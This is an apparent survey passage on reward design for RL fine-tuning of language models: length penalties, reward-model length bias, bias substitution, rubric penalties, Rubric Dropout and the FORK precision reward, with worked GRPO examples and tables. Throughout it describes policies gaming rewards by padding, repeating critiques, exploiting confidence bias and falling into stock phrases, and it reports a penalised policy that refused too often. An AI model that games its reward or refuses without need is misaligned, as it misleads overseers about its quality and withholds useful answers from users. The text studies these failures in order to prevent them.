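$$\min\!\left(\frac{25}{L},\,1\right)^{0.05}\times 0.98^{\,\text{cut}}$$

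where L is the query's length in tokens and "cut" is 1 if the query ran into the limit and 0 otherwise. The penalty is tiny: a query cut off at 30 tokens keeps 97% of its reward. But when they trained on the same week of data with and without it, the penalty reduced the average length from 27.56 to 22.89 tokens and the share of queries cut off from 82% to 38%. The average relevance score for clicked videos also rose, from 0.374 to 0.394. A small penalty may have been enough because training used only the two best and two worst of 30 candidate queries, so a slight change in reward could alter which ones it used.

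### Forms of length penalty

Lian and colleagues set the length allowance to the length of the human label, while Wen and colleagues used a fixed allowance. For the bridge prompt, suppose the allowance is 8 sentences. Let C be a response's coverage and L its number of sentences. The sound response A has C = 0.75 and L = 4. D has C = 1 and L = 16, so it scores higher than A without a length penalty.

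The simplest penalty subtracts an amount for every sentence:

$$R=C-\lambda\,\frac{L}{8}$$

A then scores 0.75 − 0.5λ and D scores 1 − 2λ, so A scores higher if λ is more than about 0.17. But the penalty also lowers the score of a four-sentence answer that nobody would call padded.

To avoid this, a designer can charge only for length beyond the allowance:

$$R=C-\lambda\,\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{L-8}{8}\right)$$

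A now receives no penalty. D exceeds the allowance by 100%, so it scores 1 − λ, and A scores higher only if λ is more than 0.25. Adding up to four sentences of padding to A would incur no penalty.

GRPO can still reinforce D even when A scores higher. With λ = 0.5, the rewards for A, B, C and D are 0.75, 0, 0 and 0.5, and the advantages are 1.35, −0.96, −0.96 and 0.58. D's advantage is positive because B and C, which have no content, bring the group's average reward below D's. It turns negative only when λ exceeds 0.75. If λ exceeds 1, D scores below B, even though D states every required point.

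A multiplied penalty can't cause that last reversal:

$$R=C\cdot\min\!\left(1,\ \frac{8}{L}\right)^{k}$$

D scores (8/16)^k, which is less than A's 0.75 when k is more than about 0.415. No matter how large k is, D scores higher than B, which always scores zero.

The two forms also differ when every response fails. Suppose a group contains only two hollow responses, one of 3 sentences and one of 16. The multiplied reward is zero for both, so GRPO makes no update. The subtracted reward is 0 for the short one and −λ for the long one, which gives advantages of 1 and −1. Training then pushes the policy towards the short hollow response as strongly as it would towards a good answer.

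A designer can prevent this by applying the length penalty only to successful responses, for example those with coverage of at least 0.75. This works best when success is a yes or no. With partial credit, a response that improves enough to reach the cut-off can score lower than before. If λ is 0.5, a 16-sentence response that states two of the four bridge points scores 0.5 with no penalty. If it states a third point, the penalty applies and its score falls to 0.25. To avoid this, the largest possible penalty has to be smaller than the value of the point that takes a response over the cut-off.

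The penalty can also be relative to the other responses in the group:

$$R=C-\lambda\,\frac{L-\bar L}{\bar L}$$

where L̄ is the group's average length, 6.75 sentences in the bridge example. A scores higher than D if λ is more than about 0.14. Subtracting L̄ in the numerator makes no difference in GRPO, which subtracts the group's average reward anyway. The useful part is the division, which makes an extra sentence cost less when all the responses are long. No fixed allowance is necessary, but the pressure to shorten also never stops, because some response is always longer than average unless they are all equal.

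### Needed sentences cost as much as empty ones

All these formulas use only the response's coverage and length, so they can't distinguish a needed sentence from an empty one. Suppose another question has 16 required points that take one sentence each. A perfect answer covers them all in 16 sentences, so it has the same coverage and length as D. With an allowance of 8 sentences, both get the same reward, although three quarters of D is padding and the perfect answer has none.

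The equal scores wouldn't matter by themselves, since GRPO never compares responses to different prompts. If every answer to the second question had 16 sentences, the penalty would cancel out within the group. The penalty does harm when the policy also writes shorter, incomplete answers, because it lowers the scores of complete answers more, which narrows or reverses their lead.

For the subtracted penalty with an allowance, each sentence beyond the eighth costs λ/8. If a question has N equally weighted points and each takes one sentence, stating another point earns 1/N. The policy therefore benefits from finishing the answer only if

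$$\frac{1}{N}>\frac{\lambda}{8},\qquad\text{or}\qquad \lambda<\frac{8}{N}$$

With sixteen points, λ has to be below 0.5. Ranking A above D on the bridge question requires λ above 0.25, so any value between 0.25 and 0.5 works for both questions. With thirty points, λ has to be between 0.25 and 0.27, and with more than thirty-two, no value works. RubricHub's medical and writing prompts average more than 30 criteria, so this problem could occur in practice.

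Multiplying the coverage score by the length penalty helps in this example. With sixteen points and one sentence for each, the reward beyond the allowance is proportional to L^(1−k), which rises with length L when k is below 1. But multiplication still discourages including a necessary point that takes several sentences to explain.

Setting a separate length allowance for each prompt would be more accurate. The emotion labels provide one automatically, because each label is a list of the right length. For an explanation, a designer could use the length of a reference answer or the number of required points, but either can be wrong. A grader that checks whether each sentence is needed addresses padding more directly, but it must read every sentence.

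### Length bias in learned reward models

A coverage reward favors length only indirectly, but a learned reward model can favor it directly, because people choose longer responses slightly more often than shorter ones. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 estimate by Findeis and colleagues that always choosing the longer response matches 57.1% of human choices on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers.

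Suppose a reward model could learn nothing except that the longer response wins 57% of the time. The Bradley–Terry loss would be lowest if the longer response scored log(0.57/0.43), or about 0.28, higher than the shorter one. The gap is small, but a policy can gain from it on every prompt by writing longer responses, which requires no knowledge of the subject.

Detailed answers are often more useful, so the preference for length is partly justified and hard to correct. An early attempt, *ODIN* (2024), trained one output of the reward model to track length and another to be independent of it, then used only the second in reinforcement learning. According to Lamparth and colleagues, a 2025 test by Bu and colleagues found that a two-output design weakened the link between reward and length but lowered overall accuracy. It more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators wanted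 the longer response.

*One Bias After Another* (Fein and colleagues, 2026) edits an existing reward model instead. The method finds the direction in the model's final layer that separates long from short responses to the same prompt, then removes that direction before the model computes a score. Post-hoc calibration (Huang and colleagues, 2025, a different group from the *FormaRL* researchers) leaves the model unchanged. It fits a smooth curve of score against length over many responses and subtracts the curve from the scores.

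Lamparth and colleagues tested both corrections on five reward models. A small Llama model wrote 64 responses to each prompt, and each reward model chose the one it scored highest. The correlations below are between score and length among responses to the same AlpacaEval prompt. The win rates compare the responses chosen after correction with those chosen before, after an adjustment for length, so 50% would mean no change:

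| Reward model | Correlation before | After removing the direction | After calibration | Win rate, direction removed | Win rate, calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 0.168 | 0.005 | 0.048 | 54.4% | 50.4% |
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | −0.061 | −0.011 | −0.099 | 46.2% | 48.7% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 0.134 | 0.087 | −0.065 | 51.5% | 50.1% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 0.065 | 0.032 | −0.138 | 51.7% | 48.2% |
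| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 0.088 | 0.041 | −0.228 | 51.8% | 51.2% |

Calibration reduced the average size of the correlation from 0.316 to 0.037 when the researchers pooled responses to all prompts, which is the usual measure. Within prompts, however, four of the five models now preferred shorter responses, and three of those four had a stronger length preference than before calibration.

One likely reason is that the pooled figure mixes differences between prompts with differences between responses. If some prompts get both longer responses and higher scores, the fitted curve will be too steep, and subtracting it will penalize length within each prompt. Choosing the best response and GRPO both compare only responses to the same prompt. On the GSM8K mathematics problems, calibration had the opposite effect and left all five models favoring longer responses. Average accuracy there was 62.06% without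 correction, 61.20% with calibration and 62.76% with the direction removed.

Removing the direction worked better overall, although it did worst on the Allen Institute model, which had not favored longer responses. The differences in win rate are mostly small, and no policy was trained on the corrected scores. The comparison also isn't independent, since Fein is an author of both the method and the test.

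### When the pressure moves to another bias

A length correction can succeed and still make the policy worse. A reward model may favor several features other than quality, such as length, confident wording and agreement with the user. Lamparth and colleagues call it reward bias substitution when suppressing one of these features leads the policy to exploit another, with no gain in true quality.

Their theory starts from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. Suppose the reward is az₁ + bz₂, where z₁ is length and z₂ is expressed confidence. If both features are normally distributed with an average of zero under the reference policy, the best policy's average confidence is

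$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[z_2]=\frac{a\,\Sigma_{12}+b\,\Sigma_{22}}{\beta}$$

Here Σ₁₂ is the covariance of length and confidence under the reference policy, and Σ₂₂ is the variance of confidence. In this model, removing the reward for length, which has weight a, changes average confidence by −aΣ₁₂/β. If longer responses tend to be less confident, Σ₁₂ is negative and average confidence rises. For example, if a and β are both 1 and Σ₁₂ is −0.3, average confidence rises by 0.3.

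By the same calculation, true quality changes by −aΣ₁₃/β, where Σ₁₃ is the covariance of length and quality. Both changes depend on the reference policy, so the same corrected reward model could improve one developer's policy and harm another's. Lamparth and colleagues use this to prove that no score computed on a fixed set of responses can always distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one, even if the set includes each response's true quality. A developer has to examine responses from policies trained before and after the correction.

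To test for substitution in practice, they trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO, using one of the Skywork reward models. They subtracted λ for every 100 tokens in a response, with λ at 0, 4 or 8, and ran each setting with four random seeds. They then asked the policies factual questions from TriviaQA and had them state how confident they were in each answer:

| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
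|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Accuracy on MMLU (multiple choice) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

Calibration error measures the gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct. Training without the length penalty left it almost unchanged, so the penalty made calibration worse. Lamparth and colleagues explain this as a shift from length to confidence. Earlier work found that reward models score confident wording higher and can score correct answers lower when they hedge. Hedging takes words, so a policy that has to be brief can save tokens and earn a higher reward by leaving it out.

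The experiment gives good evidence that the penalty does harm, but weaker evidence for this explanation. Between λ = 0 and λ = 8, the gap between average confidence and accuracy grew from 0.24 to 0.43, but only 0.04 of that increase came from higher confidence and 0.15 from lower accuracy. The researchers didn't test whether the reward model's preference for confidence drove the change, or whether the penalized policies refused more questions, which would also lower accuracy. The accuracy estimate at λ = 8 is also imprecise (95% interval 0.29 to 0.52), and the changes at λ = 4 were near the limit of statistical significance.

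The policy trained without a length penalty also had little excess length. Training capped responses at 256 tokens, and without a penalty the average grew by only 12 tokens. The stronger penalty therefore pushed responses well below their original length instead of just preventing growth. A milder penalty aimed at real padding might do less harm.

A length penalty might also favor agreeing with the user. In a separate analysis of 14,375 responses to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, Lamparth and colleagues found that responses endorsing the person's behavior were about 125 characters shorter than the others. But in the GRPO experiment, the policies were not significantly more likely to abandon an answer when a user questioned it.

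Miao and colleagues (2025) tested the same kind of penalty with three other policies and another reward model, and observed a different side effect. The penalized policy's win rate still declined late in training, and the remaining problem was that it refused too often. They showed this with examples but didn't compare refusals with those of an unpenalized run, so the evidence supports the idea of substitution but doesn't establish it.

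Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting reward biases. Twelve reported that the policy performed better after correction, but none of the 30 measured enough other features to rule out that the policy had replaced one bias with another. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and agreement with the user in the trained policy's own responses, and repeating the test with a second reference policy.

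These experiments used learned reward models, but a length penalty on coverage could have a similar side effect. A policy can shorten its answers without losing coverage by cutting text that earns no credit. This includes filler, but also caveats that aren't on the list of required points. An answer about the Tacoma Narrows Bridge might keep all four required points and drop the remark that engineers still disagree about parts of the explanation. Its coverage would stay the same and its penalty would shrink, but it would sound more certain than the evidence allows.

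## Penalising content that is unneeded or false

A length penalty penalises a needed sentence as much as an empty one. To penalise only the empty one, a reward has to depend on what the extra text says. Designers can change the list of criteria so that a response loses marks for padding or false claims, or keep the list and grade every sentence of the response separately.

### Adding criteria and raising their weights

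The simplest change is to add the same general criterion to every list. Viswanathan and colleagues did this by requiring responses to avoid excessive or off-topic information. Suppose the bridge list gains a fifth item, "every part of the response is needed", with the same weight as each of the four required points. A strict judge fails both A (the sound response), which mentions the bridge's age, and D (the padded one) on this item, so A scores 3/5 and D scores 4/5. A lenient judge passes A but not D, and the two tie at 4/5. A scores higher than D only if the judge passes A on the new item and that item weighs more than a required point.

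The item also gets a single yes/no mark for the whole response, so once D has failed it, ten more sentences about the bridge's nickname would not lower its score further.

A designer can instead give more weight to absence-based criteria. This only helps if the list has such criteria and they cover the padding. For example, a criterion against blaming an earthquake does not penalise an irrelevant paragraph about the dog. Very heavy weights can also favour responses that say very little, because such responses avoid most faults. C, the keyword list, contains no surplus text, so if the fifth item weighs four times as much as a required point, C scores 4/8, the same as D.

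*Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) instructs the judge not to give credit for length, headings or the number of examples in themselves, and not to treat a repetitive list as better coverage. This could reduce false credit, but D would still earn full coverage because it states all four points.

### Criteria written during training

A list of criteria written before training can't cover every digression the policy will learn. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a prompt that asks how to test for carbon dioxide, where the only criterion is that the response mentions limewater turning milky. Two responses both get full marks, although one adds the useful fact that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, while the other adds that the calcium carbonate it forms is slightly soluble in acid,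 which is true but beside the point.

Their method, OnlineRubrics, turns such differences between the current policy and a control policy into new criteria. The control is either the original model or the policy from the previous step. At each training step, a language model compares eight pairs of responses and writes a weighted criterion for any difference that the existing criteria don't cover. After it removes duplicates, about eight new criteria remain, and they count towards the reward in that step.

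The formal argument for this assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of the criteria on the list and others missing from it. If g_true is the update that the true reward would give and g_list is the one that the list gives, then

$$\lVert g_{\text{true}}-g_{\text{list}}\rVert\;\le\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\rVert^2\big]}\;\sum_{k\ \text{missing}}|w_k|$$

The error in the update is at most proportional to the total weight of the missing criteria. Adding one of them to the list with the right weight lowers this limit, but adding a criterion that shouldn't count does not.

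Rezaei and colleagues report improvements of up to 8% over training on fixed lists. Ryu and colleagues later compared the method with general criteria and heavier weights. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on RubricHub's medical prompts, using either two general criteria (everything must be needed, and everything must be correct), heavier weights for absence-based criteria, or OnlineRubrics. GPT-5.4 then measured coverage and precision, the share of sentences that are both needed and correct. Without seeing the criteria, it also compared each policy's responses with the original model's:

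| Reward | Coverage | Precision | Length | Win rate over original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 22.6% | 46.6% | 2,432 | – |
| Coverage alone | 35.7% | 25.5% | 9,195 | 3.1% |
| Two general criteria added | 37.6% | 27.6% | 8,457 | 4.3% |
| Heavier absence-based criteria | 36.4% | 24.2% | 9,106 | 8.5% |
| OnlineRubrics | 38.7% | 26.8% | 8,736 | 10.6% |

The lengths are almost certainly in characters, because training had a limit of 2,000 tokens. At four or five characters per token, 9,195 characters is about as long as that limit allows.

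None of the changes shortened responses by more than about 8%, and GPT-5.4 still strongly preferred the original model. OnlineRubrics had the highest coverage, so its new criteria seem mainly to have taught the policy what else to include. The original model met 40.4% of the absence-based criteria, compared with 36.9% for the policy trained with OnlineRubrics and 34.0% for the one trained with two general criteria. Ryu and colleagues ran OnlineRubrics with their own training judge, so it might do better in its original setup.

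A penalty can also change during training. *Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) includes a prompt for rewriting a penalty that has become saturated, presumably because almost no response triggers it any more. The rewritten penalty also covers weaker or partial forms of the same fault but keeps its point value.

### Penalties for habits that the reward encourages

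OnlineRubrics looks for any difference between two policies. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, search specifically for bad habits in responses that the reward favors. Their main reward is a learned reward model's score instead of coverage, and they subtract a fixed amount for each penalty that applies:

$$r_t(x,y)=r_{\text{RM}}(x,y)-\lambda\sum_{j\in B_t}h_j(x,y)$$

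B_t is the set of penalties in force at step t, and h_j is 1 if a judge finds behavior j in the response and 0 otherwise. With λ at 0.5, a response with three of the behaviors loses 1.5. This version of GRPO doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation, so the size of λ matters even when the responses have similar scores.

Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent responses, two from each of 16 prompts, with their scores and a label showing whether training is making each one more or less likely. It looks for undesirable patterns among the responses that training is reinforcing, and can propose one new penalty if a pattern appears for at least two prompts. A check rejects any penalty that duplicates an existing one. The system drops a penalty when none of the sampled responses triggers it. All this happens in the background without delaying training.

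They tested the method on counseling conversations and short stories. Without penalties, the reward model's score kept rising while scores on separate benchmarks eventually fell. The figures below are benchmark scores:

| | Counseling, best checkpoint | Counseling, steps 150–200 | Stories, best checkpoint | Stories, steps 150–200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.39 | 58.9 | 56.0 |
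| With evolving penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 | 62.1 | 60.8 |

The penalties also improved the best checkpoint, so they helped more than early stopping could have. Without the penalties, about 60% of counseling replies began with "Okay" by the end of training, and almost every story contained the word "galactic". Baldo and colleagues also retrained the reward model on the behaviors they had found, but training with that reward model alone still led to reward hacking.

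The method requires a pattern to appear for at least two prompts, so it suits stock phrases and generic filler but would probably miss a false statement that appears for only one prompt, such as a claim about a particular bridge. A judge could apply the same penalties to a coverage reward, but these experiments don't test that.

### Groups of criteria with a failure clause

All these penalties are deductions, so a response can offset one by earning credit elsewhere. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) identifies this as the main flaw of coverage rewards for medical advice. A response can miss the one decision that matters, such as telling someone to call an ambulance, and recover the lost marks with routine advice.

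The proposed remedy, ProRubric, sorts a prompt's criteria into two to five groups. A group earns credit only if the response meets all its criteria and avoids a stated failure, such as delaying urgent care. If q_k is 1 when the response complies with criterion k and φ_s is 1 when it triggers the failure clause of group s, the reward amounts to

$$R=\frac{\sum_s W_s\,(1-\varphi_s)\prod_{k\in s}q_k}{\sum_s W_s},\qquad W_s=\sum_{k\in s}|w_k|$$

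In practice, the judge reads each group as one description and gives it a single verdict.

For the bridge prompt, a designer could group the wind, the twisting and the deck's design as the explanation, and give that group the failure clause "buries the explanation in unrelated material". The wind-tunnel point would form its own group. A would then score 3/4. D states all four points but triggers the failure clause, so it would keep only the wind-tunnel credit and score 1/4.

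The effect appears before any training. Adding a needless high-risk test to the original model's answers to 300 clinical cases raised the ordinary coverage score by 0.3 points, a smaller change than a harmless paraphrase caused, but lowered the ProRubric score by 5.8 points.

They then trained Qwen3-4B with both rewards. They measured coverage on HealthBench, and appropriateness by separate HealthBench criteria that physicians had written and that training had not used:

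| | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Ordinary coverage reward | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |

ProRubric recovered well under half of the lost appropriateness, so by this measure the trained policy still gave less appropriate advice than the original model. A 42% cut in the length of answers from the policy trained on ordinary coverage did not change their appropriateness. This matters for length penalties, because a shorter answer is no more appropriate if it still omits or obscures the key decision.

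### Leaving out criteria at random

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, keep the criteria as they are but don't use all of them every time. At each training step, the reward leaves out a random share f of a prompt's criteria:

$$\tilde R=\frac{\sum_k m_k w_k g_k}{\sum_k m_k w_k}$$

Here m_k is 1 if the reward keeps criterion k in that step and 0 if it doesn't. The method scores all the responses in a group on the same kept criteria, since comparing scores based on different criteria would be meaningless. It always keeps at least three criteria and needs no extra judge calls.

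The idea is to make shortcuts less reliable. A tidy summary at the top of every answer may satisfy "well organized", but it earns nothing for this in the steps that omit the criterion. If the reward keeps each criterion independently with probability 1 − f, a response's lead over its group, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, has

$$\text{mean}=(1-f)\sum_k w_k\delta_k,\qquad \text{variance}=f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\delta_k^2$$

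where δ_k is the difference between the response's mark on criterion k and the group's average mark. With f at 0.5, a lead that comes from one criterion varies by as much as its own average. A lead spread evenly over four criteria varies by half as much. Training therefore gets a noisier signal for responses that exploit a single criterion, though Yang and colleagues present this as an intuition and not an established explanation.

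They used GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the same responses as a check. These are results for an 8-billion-parameter model, averaged over steps 400 to 600:

| | HealthBench-Hard, check score | HealthBench-Hard, false credit | ResearchQA, check score | ResearchQA, false credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All criteria | 28.2% | 40.4% | 50.4% | 37.3% |
| About 50% left out | 30.1% | 37.2% | 57.4% | 29.5% |

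False credit is the share of all criteria that the training judge accepted and Sonnet rejected. On HealthBench-Hard, the best checkpoints scored about the same with and without dropout, so the gain there came from a smaller decline later in training. Leaving out 30–50% of the criteria worked best, while leaving out 60% was slightly worse than using them all. Results on smaller models were more mixed, and each condition was run only once.

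Dropout works less well when criteria are similar, because one can still reward a shortcut when the other is missing. If two nearly identical criteria are each dropped half the time independently, both are missing in only a quarter of steps. Dropping them together raises this to half, and it further improved the check score at every model size. A method that instead gives more weight to the criteria whose marks vary most within a group scored 27.0% on HealthBench-Hard, below the run without dropout.

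Dropout doesn't penalise padding. The bridge list has four points, so the reward could omit only one at a time. D would score 1 whichever point was omitted, while A would score 1 if the wind-tunnel point was omitted and 2/3 otherwise. The check score also measures coverage, so its improvement doesn't show that responses contained less padding.

### FORK: judging each sentence

Ryu and colleagues propose FORK, a reward that combines coverage with precision. During training, a judge counts the needed and correct sentences, which were counted by hand for the bridge table at the start.

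The judge first splits the response into units of about one sentence, discarding greetings, headings and purely transitional sentences. It also marks each criterion as met or not met, as for an ordinary coverage reward, and lists the sentences that help to meet each one. Let m_{k,i} be 1 if sentence i helps to meet criterion k, and 0 otherwise.

Each criterion has one credit, which its matching sentences share equally:

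$$a_{k,i}=\frac{m_{k,i}}{\sum_{l=1}^{n}m_{k,l}},\qquad c_i=\sum_k a_{k,i}$$

Here n is the number of sentences in the response, and a_{k,i} is zero if no sentence matches criterion k. A sentence gets 1 credit for a criterion that it alone matches, or 1/3 if three sentences match it. The total credit of sentence i across all criteria is c_i. The weights w_k do not affect credit, so matching an optional criterion earns as much as matching an essential one.

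Next, the judge chooses a threshold τ for the response, and a sentence counts as needed if its credit reaches the threshold:

$$N_i=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } c_i\ge\tau\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The threshold varies because some requests call for spreading one point over many sentences. If a criterion requires a list of eight symptoms, each symptom gets only 1/8 credit but is still needed.

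The judge separately checks the facts. T_i is 1 if everything sentence i claims is correct, and 0 if any part is wrong. Precision is then the share of sentences that pass both tests, and FORK combines it with coverage C in an F-score:

$$P=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}N_iT_i,\qquad F_\beta=\frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P\,C}{\beta^2P+C}$$

If both P and C are zero, the reward is zero. When β is 1, the two count equally and the score is their harmonic mean, which is low if either is low. A larger β gives more weight to coverage. (This β is unrelated to the weight of the KL penalty.)

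Dividing the credit equally isn't enough to deal with repetition. Suppose eight of D's twelve surplus sentences repeat the required points, two for each, and the other four are digressions. Each point then has three matching sentences with 1/3 credit each. A threshold of 0.3 counts all twelve matching sentences as needed, so D gets a precision of 0.75 and an F₁ of 0.86, higher than A's. A threshold of 0.5 counts none, so D's precision is zero even though it answers the question. To avoid this, the training prompt has the judge compare the sentences above the threshold and remove any that only repeat an earlier one. At a threshold of 0.3, this leaves D with four needed sentences out of sixteen, a precision of 0.25.

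### How F₁ treats an extra sentence

A has a coverage of 0.75 and a precision of 0.75, so it scores 0.75 for any β. D has a coverage of 1 and a precision of 0.25, so its F₁ is 0.40. Raising β gives coverage more weight, but A stays ahead until β reaches about 2.83, where the two tie. With β at 1, the advantages for A, B, C and D are 1.48, −0.92, −0.92 and 0.36. As with a mild length penalty, GRPO still reinforces D in this group, but it reinforces A much more.

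A simple case shows how this changes the incentive to guess. Suppose there are M equally weighted points, and a response has n sentences, of which h each correctly state a different point while the rest are surplus. Then P is h/n, C is h/M, and

$$F_1=\frac{2h}{n+M}$$

Adding a sentence raises n by 1. If the sentence has probability p of stating a new point, it raises the expected score only when

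$$\frac{2(h+p)}{n+1+M}>\frac{2h}{n+M},\qquad\text{or}\qquad p>\frac{F_1}{2}$$

Adding a fifth sentence to A raises its expected F₁ only if the sentence has more than a 37.5% chance of stating the missing point. If the score measured only coverage, any chance above zero would be enough. A sentence that states a new point always raises F₁, so F₁ avoids the main problem with length penalties. A perfect sixteen-sentence answer to a question with sixteen points scores 1, while D scores 0.40 with the same number of sentences.

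### Results in medicine and science

Ryu and colleagues compared FORK with two alternatives on the medical prompts. One rewards the training judge's overall preference between the policy's response and the original model's, giving 1 for a win and 0.5 for a tie. The other uses F₁ but asks the judge directly whether each sentence is needed, without sharing out credit:

| Reward | Coverage | Precision | Length | Win rate, RubricHub | Win rate, HealthBench |
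|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage alone | 35.7% | 25.5% | 9,195 | 3.1% | 7.1% |
| Overall preference | 27.5% | 47.5% | 3,584 | 65.4% | 71.6% |
| F₁, need judged directly | 33.8% | 47.7% | 4,312 | 44.0% | 63.4% |
| FORK, β = 1 | 32.5% | 53.2% | 3,533 | 68.0% | 74.1% |

FORK cut average response length by more than 60% compared with rewarding coverage alone, but lowered coverage by 3.2 points. The paper's abstract compares FORK's win rates with 10.6% on RubricHub and 22.1% on HealthBench. Those are the results for OnlineRubrics, not the standard coverage reward, which did worse on both benchmarks.

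The overall preference reward achieved nearly the same win rates as FORK with a much simpler procedure, so FORK's main advantage is that its coverage is five points higher. Coverage matters when a medical answer has to include particular advice.

GPT-5.4 chose the winners using Mahmoud and colleagues' instructions, which favour short, accurate responses and so suit a reward designed to remove surplus text. With different instructions, FORK's win rates were even higher, at 84.8% and 88.6%. But Ryu and colleagues left the coverage rewards out of that comparison, so it doesn't show how much of FORK's lead over those rewards depends on the instructions.

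GPT-5.4 also rated individual qualities from 1 to 7. Conciseness rose from 1.14 with coverage alone to 4.49 with FORK, and factual correctness rose from 3.77 to 4.81, close to the original model's 4.90. Completeness also rose, from 5.34 to 5.73, even though FORK's responses met slightly fewer criteria. Perhaps the judge found the required content more easily in shorter responses.

On science prompts, they used a β of 1.25. RubricHub provided one test and ResearchQA, a set of research questions from many fields, provided another:

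| Reward | Coverage, RubricHub | Length | Win rate, RubricHub | Coverage, ResearchQA | Win rate, ResearchQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 27.3% | 2,673 | – | 48.3% | – |
| Coverage alone | 31.4% | 4,453 | 38.6% | 64.4% | 16.1% |
| Two general criteria added | 31.8% | 4,128 | 42.5% | 62.1% | 26.6% |
| FORK, β = 1.25 | 30.4% | 3,038 | 61.5% | 58.9% | 67.1% |

Ryu and colleagues describe coverage as similar across these rewards, which is fair for RubricHub. On ResearchQA, however, FORK kept only about two thirds of the gain from coverage training.

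### Why the average works less well

A simple average of precision and coverage would also penalize padding. On the medical prompts, it led to the lowest coverage of the four combinations that Ryu and colleagues tried:

| Combination | Coverage | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 26.2% | 55.3% |
| F₁ | 32.5% | 53.2% |
| F₁.₂₅ | 35.8% | 49.0% |
| F₂ | 35.5% | 43.6% |

If the reward is the average of precision and coverage, a policy can make up for missing content by writing less. A response whose only sentence correctly states one of the four bridge points has a precision of 1 and a coverage of 0.25. The average is 0.625, while F₁ is only 0.40.

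The F-score also gives a stronger incentive to fix whichever part is weaker. Differentiating it gives

$$\frac{\partial F_\beta/\partial C}{\partial F_\beta/\partial P}=\beta^2\left(\frac{P}{C}\right)^2$$

With β at 1, this ratio is 16 for the one-sentence response, so a small gain in coverage raises the score sixteen times as much as an equal gain in precision. For D, the ratio is 1/16. With a simple average, it is always 1.

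In this test, a β of 1.25 matched the coverage of the standard reward with nearly twice the precision. Raising β to 2 lowered precision without improving coverage, which the formula doesn't explain. Ryu and colleagues leave the best value as an open question.

### Repeated critiques under an F₁ reward

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) encountered problems with both recall and F₁ in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*. They trained reward models to compare two responses, write critiques of them and choose the better one. A model can choose correctly for bad reasons, so they also rewarded critiques that matched those written by people.

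They first measured recall, the share of the human critiques that the model also made. The model learned to write far too many critiques, which raised its reward but lowered its benchmark scores. Recall had looked like a good measure before training. On 49 hand-labeled examples, the most accurate setup used recall and agreed with the labels 93.9% of the time, compared with 85.7% for F₁ with the same judge and critiques. But those examples came from models that had not been trained on recall, so they couldn't show how easily a model would learn to exploit it.

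F₁ worked better at first, but after longer training the model began to repeat the same critiques. Its responses became very long, and its critique reward rose while its reward for choosing the better response fell.

Repetition can raise F₁ if the judge counts every copy as a match. Suppose people made two criticisms, and the model makes one of the same criticisms and an unfounded one. Its precision, recall and F₁ are all 0.5. If it repeats the matching criticism, precision rises to 2/3 and F₁ to 0.57. That would raise the critique reward from 0 to 1, because the reward was 1 for any F₁ above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. This is only one possible explanation, since the longer runs also used a second model that had learned to predict the reward and may have made its own errors.

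Wang and colleagues responded by telling the judge to check for repeated arguments before comparing critiques. They don't report how well this worked. FORK's instruction to remove duplicates has the same purpose, so its precision score depends on the judge recognizing repeated points even when they are worded differently.

### Errors in deciding what is needed

To test how well FORK identifies unneeded sentences, Ryu and colleagues removed sentences from 40 of the original model's responses (723 sentences in total), first those that FORK labelled unneeded and then the needed ones. Coverage hardly fell until they had removed 40% of all sentences. When they instead asked the judge directly which sentences were unneeded, coverage fell gradually from the start.

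FORK had classified 51% of the sentences as unneeded, so some of its later deletions removed required content. The test also checks FORK's classifications using coverage, which is based on the same criteria. It shows that most deleted sentences didn't help to meet the listed criteria, but a reader might still have wanted them.

This is FORK's main limitation. Adding a correct sentence about the slipped cable band to A leaves its coverage unchanged but lowers its precision from 3/4 to 3/5 and its F₁ from 0.75 to 0.67. FORK therefore depends more on a complete list than coverage does. In the medical results, GPT-5.4 rated FORK's responses safer than the original model's (6.06 compared with 5.46), which suggests that the policy didn't generally drop important warnings.

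FORK also depends on the judge's reliability. On the 40 responses, the training judge's direct decisions about which sentences were needed correlated at only 0.534 with the majority view of three stronger models. Ryu and colleagues designed the credit system to avoid relying on those decisions. The choice of threshold, which FORK does use, correlated at 0.760, and the fact check at 0.703. They don't give a separate correlation for matching sentences to criteria, although every later step depends on that matching.

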